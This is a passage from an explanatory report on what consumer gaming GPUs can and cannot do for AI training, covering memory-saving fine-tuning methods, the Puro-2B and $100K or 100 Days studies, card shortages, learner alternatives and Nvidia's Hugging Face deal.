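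2. It moves these numbers to the PC's main memory. The card holds only two layers at a time, one for the current calculation and one on its way in or out.
3. It keeps few of the layers' results and recalculates the rest during the backward run.
4. It uses large batches, so that the calculation for one layer lasts long enough to hide the copying of the next.

The PC then needs about 54 GB of main memory, which is close to the limit of a high-end gaming machine. An RTX 4090, with 24 GB, can train models of up to 14 billion parameters with the same software.

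But a model that fits on a card can still take too long to train. The RTX 4090 trained the 7-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens a second. Developers now often train even small models on a trillion tokens or more, which would take over seven years at that speed.

### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

People with one card usually start from an open-weight model that somebody else has pretrained, and fine-tune it. Adjusting every parameter takes nearly as much memory as pretraining. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to each layer:

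*output = input × W + s × input × A × B*

W is the layer's original matrix, A and B are the new matrices, and s is a fixed number that sets the strength of the addition. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, which is about 16.8 million parameters. If A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096, together they have 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of W. At 16 bytes per parameter, training A and B takes 2 MB instead of the 268 MB needed to train W.

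The product of A and B is as large as W, but because A and B contain so few numbers, it can only make simple changes to the layer. LoRA assumes that a pretrained model needs only simple changes to learn a new task. This assumption held for the four models in the LoRA experiments, where the method did as well as full fine-tuning or better. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but still needed a third of the memory, because the original parameters had to stay on the GPUs.

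*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) therefore stores each original parameter in four bits. The card unpacks a layer's parameters into 16 bits just before using them, then discards the unpacked copy. Training changes only the added matrices, which stay in 16 bits because four-bit numbers are too coarse to record small corrections.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Most parameters in a trained model lie close to zero, so evenly spaced values would leave several rarely used. QLoRA places the values closer together near zero, so that each represents roughly the same number of parameters. It also gives every block of 64 parameters its own scaling constant, so an unusually large parameter reduces accuracy only within its block. These 32-bit constants add half a bit per parameter, so QLoRA compresses them too, which saves about 3 GB on a model with 65 billion parameters.

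For a 7-billion-parameter model, *QLoRA* measured 5,048 MB for the four-bit parameters and 26 MB for the added matrices. The first figure is higher than the 3.5 GB expected at half a byte per parameter, partly because of the constants stored for quantization. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model took more than 780 GB of memory in 16 bits and less than 48 GB with QLoRA. A 33-billion-parameter model fitted on a 24 GB gaming card, and fine-tuning it as a chatbot took less than 12 hours. *ModuLoRA* (2023) used two-bit parameters to fit a 65-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card.

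QLoRA's 33-billion-parameter chatbot reached 97.8% of the 2023 ChatGPT's score on a set of test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, though Dettmers and colleagues warned that such tests were not trustworthy. They also found that the usual way of applying LoRA, which adds matrices to only two parts of each layer, did not match full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding matrices throughout the model did match it, and used almost no extra memory because the matrices are so small.

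### Why several cards do not add up

Two RTX 5090s have 64 GB of memory between them but do not behave like one 64 GB card. The simplest way to share the work is to give each card a complete copy of the model, train each copy on different examples, and average their corrections to the model after every step. With this method, a second card nearly doubles the training speed but does not allow a larger model.

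To train a larger model, the cards have to divide its data among themselves. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed doing this in three stages. For a 7-billion-parameter model on four cards, their method gives these figures:

| What the four cards divide | Memory needed on each card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 GB |
| Main copies of the parameters and Adam's averages | 49 GB |
| The above, and the corrections | 38.5 GB |
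| The above, and the working copies of the parameters | 28 GB |

Only the last arrangement fits on an RTX 5090, with 4 GB to spare for working data. Each card has to fetch the three-quarters of the parameters it lacks (10.5 GB) for the forward run and again for the backward run, then receive another 10.5 GB of corrections. It therefore receives 31.5 GB per training step and sends the same amount. How long this takes depends on the interconnect.

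| Link between two GPUs | Speed, both directions together | Time for one step's transfers |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H200 | 900 GB per second | 0.07 seconds |
| PCIe Gen 5 on an RTX 5090, in theory | 128 GB per second | 0.5 seconds |
| The same, measured with Nvidia's standard driver | 32 GB per second | 2 seconds |

The measurement in the last row comes from a Tsinghua University cluster. It is low because Nvidia bans direct transfers between gaming cards, so the data has to go through main memory. A card that trains at around 4,000 tokens a second needs two seconds for a batch of 8,000 tokens, so with the standard driver it could spend as long on transfers as on calculation. A bigger batch would reduce the share of time spent on transfers, but it would need more than the 4 GB of memory that is left.

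Data moving between the cards has to pass through main memory, so Schultheis and Alistarh leave a copy of the parameters there. Each card reads that copy when needed instead of getting the parameters from the other cards. With four RTX 4090s they trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 7,800 tokens a second and a 32-billion-parameter one at 3,400. In both cases the cards reached more than half of their theoretical speed.

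For small models, the link hardly matters. In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition transformer on RTX A6000 workstation cards and measured how many images they processed per unit of energy. With one card, slowing the PCIe slot from 16 to 4 GB per second reduced that number by only 3%. With two cards, adding an NVLink connector helped when batches were small but made no difference when they were large.

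### "$100K or 100 Days"

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, measured how far university hardware could go at the time. They first surveyed 50 academic AI researchers from 35 institutions in April 2024, about 60% of them doctoral students. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with the cluster at three out of five or lower. Researchers could typically use one to eight GPUs for a few days per experiment, and some could use them for weeks. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s.

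The researchers surveyed mostly kept to work their hardware could handle. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% for analysing trained models. Only 17% pretrained language models or similar systems, and these all had fewer than a billion parameters. The percentages are rough because the survey had only 50 responses and recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth.

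Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to repeat the training of several published models. For each model and set of GPUs, they tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, timed a few training steps with each, and scaled the fastest time up to the full run. The table gives the results for Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the training data and settings. The prices cover the GPUs and the rest of the computer, and are based on the costs that Khandelwal and colleagues listed.

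| Parameters | Two RTX 3090s ($4,100) | Eight RTX 3090s ($20,900) | Four A100s ($83,500) | Four H100s ($127,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 days | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 410 million | 69 days | 19 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 1 billion | 109 days | 30 days | 18 days | 8 days |
| 2.8 billion | 1,040 days | 177 days | 71 days | 31 days |
| 6.9 billion | 7,157 days | 1,250 days | 170 days | 69 days |

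The paper's title comes from the billion-parameter row. A group could train that model in 8 days on H100s that cost about $130,000, or in about 108 days (109 in the full results) on a gaming machine that costs about $4,000. If both machines last five years, the gaming machine is also cheaper per run, at about $245 compared with about $560 for the H100s, leaving out electricity. But few students can wait three and a half months for one result, and a study that compares four versions of a training method needs four runs.

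Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on two RTX 3090s would take nearly twenty years, 66 times as long as the billion-parameter model, though it has only about seven times as many parameters. On four H100s, it takes about nine times as long as the smaller model. By the 16-byte rule it needs 110 GB, and two RTX 3090s have 48 GB, so the computer has to keep moving data between the cards and main memory. None of the methods tested could train it on a single RTX 3090.

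The same results show that adding gaming cards speeds up training unevenly. Training the billion-parameter model took 72, 36, 18 and 9 days on one, two, four and eight A100s, so each doubling halved the time. On the same numbers of RTX 3090s, it took 370, 109, 77 and 30 days. The second card more than tripled the speed because the two could divide the model's data between them, but going from two cards to four cut the time by less than a third.

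Software settings also mattered a great deal. Four A100s needed 41 days to train the billion-parameter model with ordinary settings and 18 with the best ones. In López-Rauhut and colleagues' vision experiment, lower precision, PyTorch's compiler and a faster attention routine together quadrupled the work done per unit of energy. Cards older than Nvidia's 2018 generation could not use any of the three, so a cheap second-hand card may be further behind newer ones than its advertised speed suggests.

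Khandelwal and colleagues cared about pretraining at universities because companies do not always find out why their models work. OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, in 2021, and many people credited its success to the way it compared matching and non-matching pairs during training. It took about two years for controlled experiments to show that this method deserved less of the credit.

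### Puro-2B

In August 2026, Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported in *Puro-2B* that they had pretrained a language model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on RTX 5090 gaming cards. They used 24 cards for the first 439 billion tokens, which took ten days, and 96 cards for the remaining 960 billion, which took seven. In total, they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and used 22,514 GPU-hours, which they estimated cost about $6,900.

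They chose the card for its price. They divided each GPU's theoretical speed by its hourly cost:

| GPU | FP16 speed, calculations per second | Memory | Cost per hour | Calculations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 80 GB | $1.79 | 0.63 billion billion |
| H200 | 990 trillion | 141 GB | $4.00 | 0.89 billion billion |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 504 trillion | 96 GB | $1.89 | 0.96 billion billion |
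| RTX 5090 | 210 trillion | 32 GB | $0.31 | 2.43 billion billion |

The RTX 5090 came out far ahead even with its tensor cores limited to half speed. Its FP8 circuits also made training 1.36 times as fast, and FP8 training needed only about 2% more calculation to match the quality of 16-bit training. Nvidia's Blackwell server accelerators have these circuits too, but Luo and colleagues could not get the accelerators because of cost and policy restrictions.

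The comparison somewhat favours the gaming card. The first three prices are what a rental firm charges, including its profit. For the RTX 5090, the group used its own cost for hardware and electricity, spread over five years, because Nvidia's licence keeps the card off most public rental platforms. Even at twice the price, the RTX 5090 would have offered about a quarter more calculation per dollar than the RTX PRO 6000.

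The group had to work around the card's small memory and slow links:

- They split the model by layers. In the first stage one card held 18 layers and another held 10, and in the second stage four cards shared them. Only the results at the boundaries had to cross PCIe. Splitting each matrix across cards would have meant transfers within every layer.
- They modified Nvidia's driver so that cards in the same server could exchange data directly, which raised the speed in both directions from 32 to 111 GB per second. A second change did the same for cards in different servers. They did not publish its details because of Nvidia's licence terms, and warned that Nvidia supports neither change.
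- They did the matrix multiplications inside the layers in FP8, which also shrank the results the cards had to keep for the backward run. The main copies of the parameters stayed in higher precision.
- They connected the servers, with eight cards in each, by InfiniBand.

With 24 cards, each averaged 238 trillion calculations per second, about 73% of the theoretical maximum for the mix of FP8 and 16-bit work. With 96, each averaged 192 trillion, because the cards spent more time exchanging corrections. Four times as many cards therefore did about 3.2 times as much work per second.

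Puro-2B averaged 57.8% across 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, both from 2024, averaged 55.1% and 60.7%. Luo and colleagues did not check all of Puro-2B's training data for test questions, so some of its scores may be too high. They estimated that training Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged lower than Puro-2B, would cost about $1.5 million at rental prices.

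The $6,900 covers only the GPU time of the final run. It leaves out failed and experimental runs, data preparation, the processors and network around the cards, and salaries. It is the price of using a cluster for 17.6 days, while buying 96 RTX 5090s would cost $192,000 at launch price. Yanfu Investments supplied some of the group's GPU time, which allowed it to go from 24 cards to 96.

A group with one eight-card machine would need about 117 days to run the same GPU-hours, and a student with one card would need about two and a half years. A small group might choose a shorter run, since an earlier version of Puro-2B, trained on two-thirds as many tokens for about $4,400, beat Qwen2-1.5B on average. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their method extends to larger models, and they name the card's memory as a likely obstacle.

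### The distance to the largest models

Puro-2B took about 36,000 times as much calculation as AlexNet, which was among the most demanding networks anyone had trained by 2012, but Puro-2B is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists the calculation and hardware used for notable models. The last column below shows how long one RTX 5090 would need at the 238 trillion calculations per second that Luo and colleagues reached, if memory were no obstacle.

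| Model | Calculations for training | Processors used | One RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 | Half an hour |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10,000 | 41 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 | 2,800 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 67,000 years |
| Puro-2B (2026) | 1.7 × 10²² | 24, then 96 | 2.2 years |

The computation used to train the largest models grew about a billionfold between AlexNet, in 2012, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Over roughly the same period, the peak speed of a top gaming card, at the precision people use for training, rose about 130-fold and its memory about elevenfold. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from using more processors, more expensive ones and longer runs. In 2012 a doctoral student could build one of the world's best image recognisers on two gaming cards, but nobody could now train a leading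 chatbot that way in any practical amount of time.

Most published research happens far below that level. In the 2026 study of GPUs in language-research papers, Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, while setups with three to eight became more common. The median paper in 2025 used hardware with the peak speed of about six RTX 5090s. These shares cover only papers that stated both the type and number of GPUs, which were fewer than four in ten of those studied.

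GPU needs also varied by topic. Papers on AI agents, programming models and language modelling reported the most powerful hardware, while papers on grammar, sentiment and the structure of conversation reported much less powerful hardware. A student with one card can therefore still choose a field where having one card is normal. The best-equipped fifth of papers were only somewhat more likely than the others to become highly cited (14.5% against 9.1%).

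### What a desk machine is still good for

A gaming card can still pretrain small models that do one thing. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes a model that turns text into 256-by-256-pixel images. Its developers pretrained it on one RTX 4090 in 149 hours and put the cost at $49, against $2,000 to $5,000 for comparable models. The RTX 4090 was about twice as fast as an A40, a 2020 server card with twice the memory. Training used only about 15 GB, so the A40's extra memory didn't help.

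Experiments with existing models suit a desktop machine even better. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that read text as pictures of words instead of tokens. Each job ran on a single RTX 4090 or a closely related card. The project took about 527 GPU-hours, including failed runs, so one card could have done it all in about 22 days. *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026) compares LoRA-style ways of fine-tuning small language models, also on one RTX 4090.

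Researchers can also run an open-weight model to study how it works, test its answers or look for ways to make it safer or faster. An RTX 5090 can run models of up to about 14 billion parameters in FP16, or about 50 billion in four bits, with a few gigabytes of memory left for the text the model is processing.

A desk machine is of little use for questions about pretraining at scale, such as how the choice of data affects a model with 100 billion parameters. Even at 7 billion parameters, a controlled comparison on gaming cards would take years. Trillion-parameter models are also too large for a desk machine to run, because holding one in memory at four bits per parameter takes at least 16 RTX 5090s. A group that needs such a model has to rent or borrow accelerators.

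The methods that keep gaming cards useful also make their users more dependent on Nvidia. Schultheis and Alistarh wrote their software in C++ and CUDA, using Nvidia's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for attention. Dettmers and colleagues released CUDA kernels for four-bit training. Luo and colleagues built Puro-2B on Nvidia's training software and modified Nvidia's driver to get around the card's limits.

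## Shortages of gaming cards and the other ways into the field

All of these methods depend on a student being able to get a card. The RTX 5090 had a list price of $1,999 in 2025, but trade sources in late 2026 report street prices several times that. There were also shortages in 2017–18 and 2021, when cryptocurrency miners bought the cards before students could. This time, AI companies are competing for the parts that go into the cards.

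### A chip goes where it earns more

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. It books capacity at TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the chips on silicon discs called wafers, and it buys memory chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In 2020 Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's gaming cards and TSMC made the A100, a data-center chip, so Nvidia could not shift wafers from one product to the other. Since 2022 TSMC has made both kinds of chip, on closely related production processes.

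The table compares three current products by price per gigabyte of memory and per large processor chip. The RTX PRO 6000 price is approximate, and the B200 price is the range that Sheinberg and colleagues gave for one Blackwell GPU.

| Product | Price | Memory | Price per GB | Large chips inside | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 32 GB | $62 | 1 | $1,999 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $8,500 | 96 GB | $89 | 1 | $8,500 |
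| B200 | $30,000–$40,000 | 180 GB | $167–$222 | 2 | $15,000–$20,000 |

The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 use the same GB202 chip and the same type of memory. With 96 GB of that memory, Nvidia can make either three RTX 5090s, which sell for $5,997 in total and use three chips, or one RTX PRO 6000, which sells for $8,500 and uses one chip. If either chips or memory are short, the professional card brings in more revenue from them, as long as enough customers want it.

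The B200's lead per gigabyte largely disappears after adjusting for the factory capacity its memory uses. It uses high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor, and Micron has said that this takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary PC memory. Dividing the B200's figure by three gives $56 to $74, about the same as the RTX 5090. The B200's main advantage, shown in the last column, is that each large chip brings in at least seven times as much as it would in a gaming card.

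These are the prices buyers pay, and card makers and shops keep part of the money. Nvidia's gross margin is also lower on gaming than overall. S&P Global (2026) put the gaming margin at 58.46% for the quarter to July 2026, when the overall margin was 75%.

A shortage of accelerators does not always hurt gamers. In 2023 and 2024 the main bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins an accelerator's processor to its stacked memory. Gaming cards skip that step, so making fewer of them would not have produced many more H100 accelerators. The two products compete more directly when wafers and memory run short.

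### When miners outbid everyone

Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, used to pay people who helped run its network by guessing numbers. For each guess, the computer had to look up entries scattered through a table of a few gigabytes, so memory speed limited how fast it could guess. Gaming cards suited this work because they were cheap and had fast memory.

A miner treats a card as an investment. Suppose a card costs $700 and earns $7 a day after electricity (invented figures), so it pays for itself in 100 days. A miner who expects those earnings to last 300 days would profit at any price below $2,100. A student's card earns nothing, so the student can pay only what their budget allows.

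The price of ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from about $8 at the start of 2017 to about $1,400 in January 2018. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought more than three million graphics cards in 2017, worth $776 million. Nvidia asked shops to put gamers first and suggested a limit of two cards per order. Scientists also had trouble getting cards. Dan Werthimer, who searched for extraterrestrial signals at Berkeley, told the BBC in February 2018 that his group could not get the GPUs it needed for some of its telescopes.

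Ether then lost most of its value, and miners sold their cards second-hand. This helped students but hurt Nvidia, which had too many unsold gaming cards. In 2022 the company paid $5.5 million to settle an American regulator's complaint that it had not told investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales in fiscal 2018.

The second boom was worse because it came during a worldwide chip shortage and a pandemic that kept people at home with their PCs. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners took about 700,000 cards in the first three months of 2021, a quarter of the market. By May, shops in Germany were charging around three times the list price for Nvidia's newest cards.

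Nvidia responded with another case of versioning. From February 2021, the driver for the new RTX 3060 halved the card's speed when it detected the memory pattern of ether mining. Nvidia extended the limit to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards in May. It offered miners a separate line, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor, with no monitor output. Training a neural network did not trigger the limit, so researchers could still use the limited cards at full speed.

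The limit worked only partly. In March Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed it, and by late summer mining software could run limited cards at about 70% of their full mining speed. Programmers bypassed the limit completely in May 2022. Ethereum stopped rewarding miners that September, when it switched to a system that needs very little computation, and demand from miners collapsed.

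The separate mining cards would have been bad for students in the long run. Miners can resell a used gaming card to someone who wants to play games or learn to train networks, but mining cards have no monitor output, so they are much harder to resell to either group.

### What Nvidia has confirmed about 2026

On 25 February 2026 Nvidia reported that gaming revenue had grown 41% over the year, to $16.0 billion. Its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* warned that supply constraints would hold gaming back in the next quarter "and beyond". When an analyst asked whether gaming could still grow that year, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said supply would be "very tight" for a couple of quarters and that it was too early to know (*Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, NVIDIA, 2026).

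The shortage had not eased by August 2026, when Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) and said the AI build-out was a large part of the cause. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck for the company as a whole until at least the end of fiscal 2028, which is January 2028.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money* reports that Nvidia also acknowledged slower sales of consumer PCs, which it blamed on high prices for memory and whole systems. That explanation is about prices putting buyers off, not about Nvidia choosing to ship fewer cards. Outsiders can no longer check the effect because Nvidia has stopped reporting gaming revenue separately.

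### What trade sources report

The claims that Nvidia has deliberately moved chips away from gamers come from people in the supply chain and from leakers. In October a leaker posted what was supposedly a factory notice saying that Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090s and that a new version of the RTX 5080, with 24 GB of memory, would become the top gaming card. A second leaker agreed and added that the GB202 chip would now go only into professional and data-centre cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* said that the claim was unverified and that Nvidia had not announced it. The prices above make the claim believable, but someone could also have used them to invent it.

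A month later, posts on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for distributors, claimed that Nvidia had told card makers to expect 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs between November 2026 and January 2027. The posts covered only China. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* cites reports of an earlier cut of 15% to 20% in January. If both reports are right and nothing else changed in between, the two cuts together leave card makers with 56% to 68% of the supply they had before January.

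Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that industry sources expected the wafers saved on gaming cards to go to data-centre chips. Server makers told the paper that new orders for one such chip, the B300, took 26 to 40 weeks to deliver. The paper also claimed that mass production of the next gaming generation, the RTX 60 series, could start later than the planned end of 2027.

Meanwhile, TechPowerUp noted that card makers were steering distributors towards the RTX 30 series of 2020. These older cards are still useful to a beginner. An RTX 3060 with 12 GB of memory runs CUDA and PyTorch and speeds up FP16 calculations, though it lacks the FP8 circuits that made Puro-2B cheap to train.

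The mining booms left a supply of used cards because Nvidia had already built those cards. Chips that go into B300 modules never become gaming cards, and a student cannot plug a module discarded by a data centre into a PC. If the reports are accurate, the second-hand market of 2029 will have fewer recent gaming cards.

### Learning without a gaming card

Beginners have other options. The next table shows how fast several machines could run a 30-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter (15 GB) if memory read speed were the only limit.

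| Machine | Memory | Reading speed, GB per second | Most tokens per second | Runs CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 119 | Yes |
| Nvidia T4 in an online notebook | 16 GB | 320 | 21 | Yes |
| Apple Mac Studio (M3 Ultra, 2025) | Up to 512 GB | 819 | 55 | No |
| PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (2025) | Up to 128 GB | 256 | 17 | No |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (2025) | 128 GB | 273 | 18 | Yes |

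**Online notebooks.** Google lends GPUs for free through Colab and Kaggle, its site for data-science competitions. Both offer notebooks, web pages for running code on a remote computer. The GPU has often been a T4, a server accelerator from 2018. A student can use it to learn PyTorch, train small networks and fine-tune a small language model with QLoRA. The CUDA libraries are the same as on a GeForce card.

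Students who use free Colab cannot do long, uninterrupted work. Sessions last at most about 12 hours, Google does not guarantee a GPU, and files on the remote computer disappear afterwards unless the user has saved them elsewhere. The image model Asuka-FM, which took 149 hours on an RTX 4090, would need at least 13 sessions at that card's speed, and the T4 is slower. Students also don't learn how to install drivers or keep a machine running.

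Apple's recent computers have one pool of memory that the processor and graphics circuits share, so a Mac with a lot of memory can hold models that would need several gaming cards. The 512 GB Mac Studio cost $9,499 at launch and could run a 70-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights, which does not fit on an RTX 5090, at up to 23 tokens a second. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 also shares memory this way in Windows and Linux PCs, but its memory is much slower.

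Owners of these machines learn to run, test and compare open-weight models and to fine-tune small ones, but they do not learn CUDA. A PyTorch program can often run on a Mac after the owner changes the word "cuda" to "mps", the name for Apple's graphics system, but code with custom CUDA kernels fails. AMD's machine, which uses ROCm, has the same problem with these kernels.

Someone who learns on a Mac may still use Nvidia hardware later. PyTorch code moves from a Mac to a rented H100 as easily as in the other direction. Apple's own framework, MLX, gained CUDA support in 2025, so even a student who learned only Apple's tools can run programs on an Nvidia server.

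**Small desktop AI computers.** Nvidia sells the DGX Spark to people who want more memory in a desktop machine. It went on sale in October 2025 for $3,999, twice the list price of an RTX 5090. It combines an Nvidia processor and a Blackwell GPU in a box small enough to hold in one hand, and it runs the same software as Nvidia's servers. Users can fine-tune models that don't fit on a gaming card. They can also connect two boxes to practise splitting a model between machines, which few students with a single card try.

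The DGX Spark's drawback is that its memory is less than a sixth as fast as the RTX 5090's, so a small model that fits on both runs much faster on the gaming card. A beginner on a tighter budget could buy Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a circuit board for robotics projects that also runs CUDA and has 8 GB of shared memory. Nvidia cut its price to $249 in December 2024. The shortage affects both machines because they need memory chips.

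For a few dollars, anyone can send requests to a finished model that runs in a company's data centre. Students learn to write instructions, build applications and measure how often a model is wrong, and they can work with far larger models than any desktop computer could hold. They learn little about training models this way. The company can run the model on Nvidia, Google or AMD chips without the user noticing.

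Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025. A researcher writes the training program on an ordinary laptop, and Tinker runs the heavy calculations on the company's GPUs. The researcher chooses the data and decides what the model should learn from each example, and so learns a good deal about fine-tuning. The company handles CUDA and splits the model across GPUs.

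Some of these routes can still lead people to use Nvidia's chips. People who use notebooks or the DGX Spark learn CUDA directly, and those who start on a Mac usually learn a framework that also runs on Nvidia's chips. Paid access takes people furthest from the hardware and gives them no reason to prefer any chip.

### The Hugging Face agreement

Many of these learners use Hugging Face, whatever machine they own. The site hosts open-weight models and datasets, and its free Transformers library lets a student download a model and run it with a few lines of Python. In September 2026, Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang put the site's users at more than 18 million and its models at more than 3 million.

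That works out at about $718 per user, roughly the price of a good gaming card. GeForce customers paid Nvidia for their cards and became possible CUDA programmers as a side effect. In this deal, Nvidia would pay to reach people already working with AI, including those on Macs and AMD machines. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as a way to tighten Nvidia's grip on the software and tools developers use.

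Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, keep supporting other companies' chips, and not require Nvidia hardware. Nvidia could keep that promise and still benefit by making sure that new models run well on its GPUs the day they appear, or by listing its GPUs first among the hosting options. Hugging Face already runs its paid hosting on Nvidia GPUs, as Fortune (2026) noted shortly before the deal. Nvidia might also use the site to fill cloud capacity it has guaranteed for customers and cannot otherwise use. cuDNN worked similarly, since it was free to every framework but fast only on Nvidia's cards.

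Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. Its results of 17 November listed only an agreement, and the company expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. On 28 October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key point through which AI models reach their users. CNBC separately confirmed an inquiry, but not those specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

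Officials have also looked at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, the company behind SLURM, the queueing software George used in the Regis classroom, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters story by 鲍. They are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment too. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and this one began under the Biden administration and may run for years. It could still affect learners, because regulators can turn a blog-post promise like Huang's into a binding condition of the sale.

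## How much of Nvidia's market position the pipeline explains

Nvidia has agreed to pay almost $13 billion for a site where people learn and share AI, so it clearly values the site's users. The deal does not show how much of Nvidia's current business began with students and gaming cards. One way to find out is to measure Nvidia's lead in several places and see whether it is largest among the people gaming cards would have influenced most.

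### From games to data centres

For most of Nvidia's history, games were its main business. The table gives sales in billions of dollars, from the company's published results.

| Period | Total | Games | Data centres | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2017 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Fiscal 2020 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 27% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 26.9 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 39% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 56% |
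| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 88% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 57.0 | 4.3 | 51.2 | 90% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 115.8 | Not reported | 107.6 | 93% |

Nvidia's data-centre sales first exceeded its gaming sales over a full year in fiscal 2023, which ended two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In fiscal 2025, gaming sales were still nearly three times their fiscal 2017 level, but data-centre sales had grown almost 140-fold over the same period.

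Nvidia's revenue outside data centres was about $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, as Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Outsiders can't tell how much of that came from games, because Nvidia has reported only two segments, Data Center and Edge Computing, since the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) shows that in all eight quarters Nvidia has presented under both the old and new segments, Edge Computing equals the sum of four older lines: gaming, professional graphics, cars, and a small remainder.

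A year earlier, games made up $4.3 billion of the $5.8 billion in sales outside data centres, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. At the same proportion, games would now bring in about $6 billion, or 5% of Nvidia's sales. The true figure may be lower, because scarce memory has held back gaming cards and the segment also appears to include newer products such as the DGX Spark.

Nvidia's revenue figures cannot show whether gaming cards led to later data-centre sales. If a student buys a $500 card and ten years later persuades an employer to buy $5 million of accelerators, Nvidia records $500 under gaming and $5 million under data centres.

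### Chips named in research papers

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, includes a Compute Index that tracks which chips researchers use. Its partner Zeta Alpha counts mentions of particular chips in openly available AI papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 49,339 mentions for the year, including 44,715 (about 91%) of Nvidia chips.

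| Chip | Projected mentions, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 15,327 | +0.4% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 9,823 | +111% |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 | 6,557 | +9% |
| Apple chips | 998 | +35% |
| Nvidia B100, B200 and B300 | 902 | About 4.5 times as many |
| AMD accelerators | 472 | +88% |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 213 | +56% |

The RTX 4090 alone accounts for about one in seven Nvidia mentions. Researchers name this gaming card, which Nvidia's licence bars from data centres, almost 14 times as often as all the AMD accelerators in the index combined. Mentions of the older RTX 3090 fell by 23%, and those of the V100 by 34%.

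Apple's place in the table also supports the idea that people do research on machines they already own. Apple does not sell AI accelerators for data centres, yet its chips now appear in more papers than AMD's. However, Apple's chips account for only 2% of all mentions.

Nvidia's share of chip mentions in AI papers has hardly changed in two years. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* puts it at 91% for that year, from 44,389 mentions. The title overstates the result because the index counts mentions rather than papers, so a paper that names two chips can count twice and one that names none is left out.

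There are several other reasons to treat the 91% with care:

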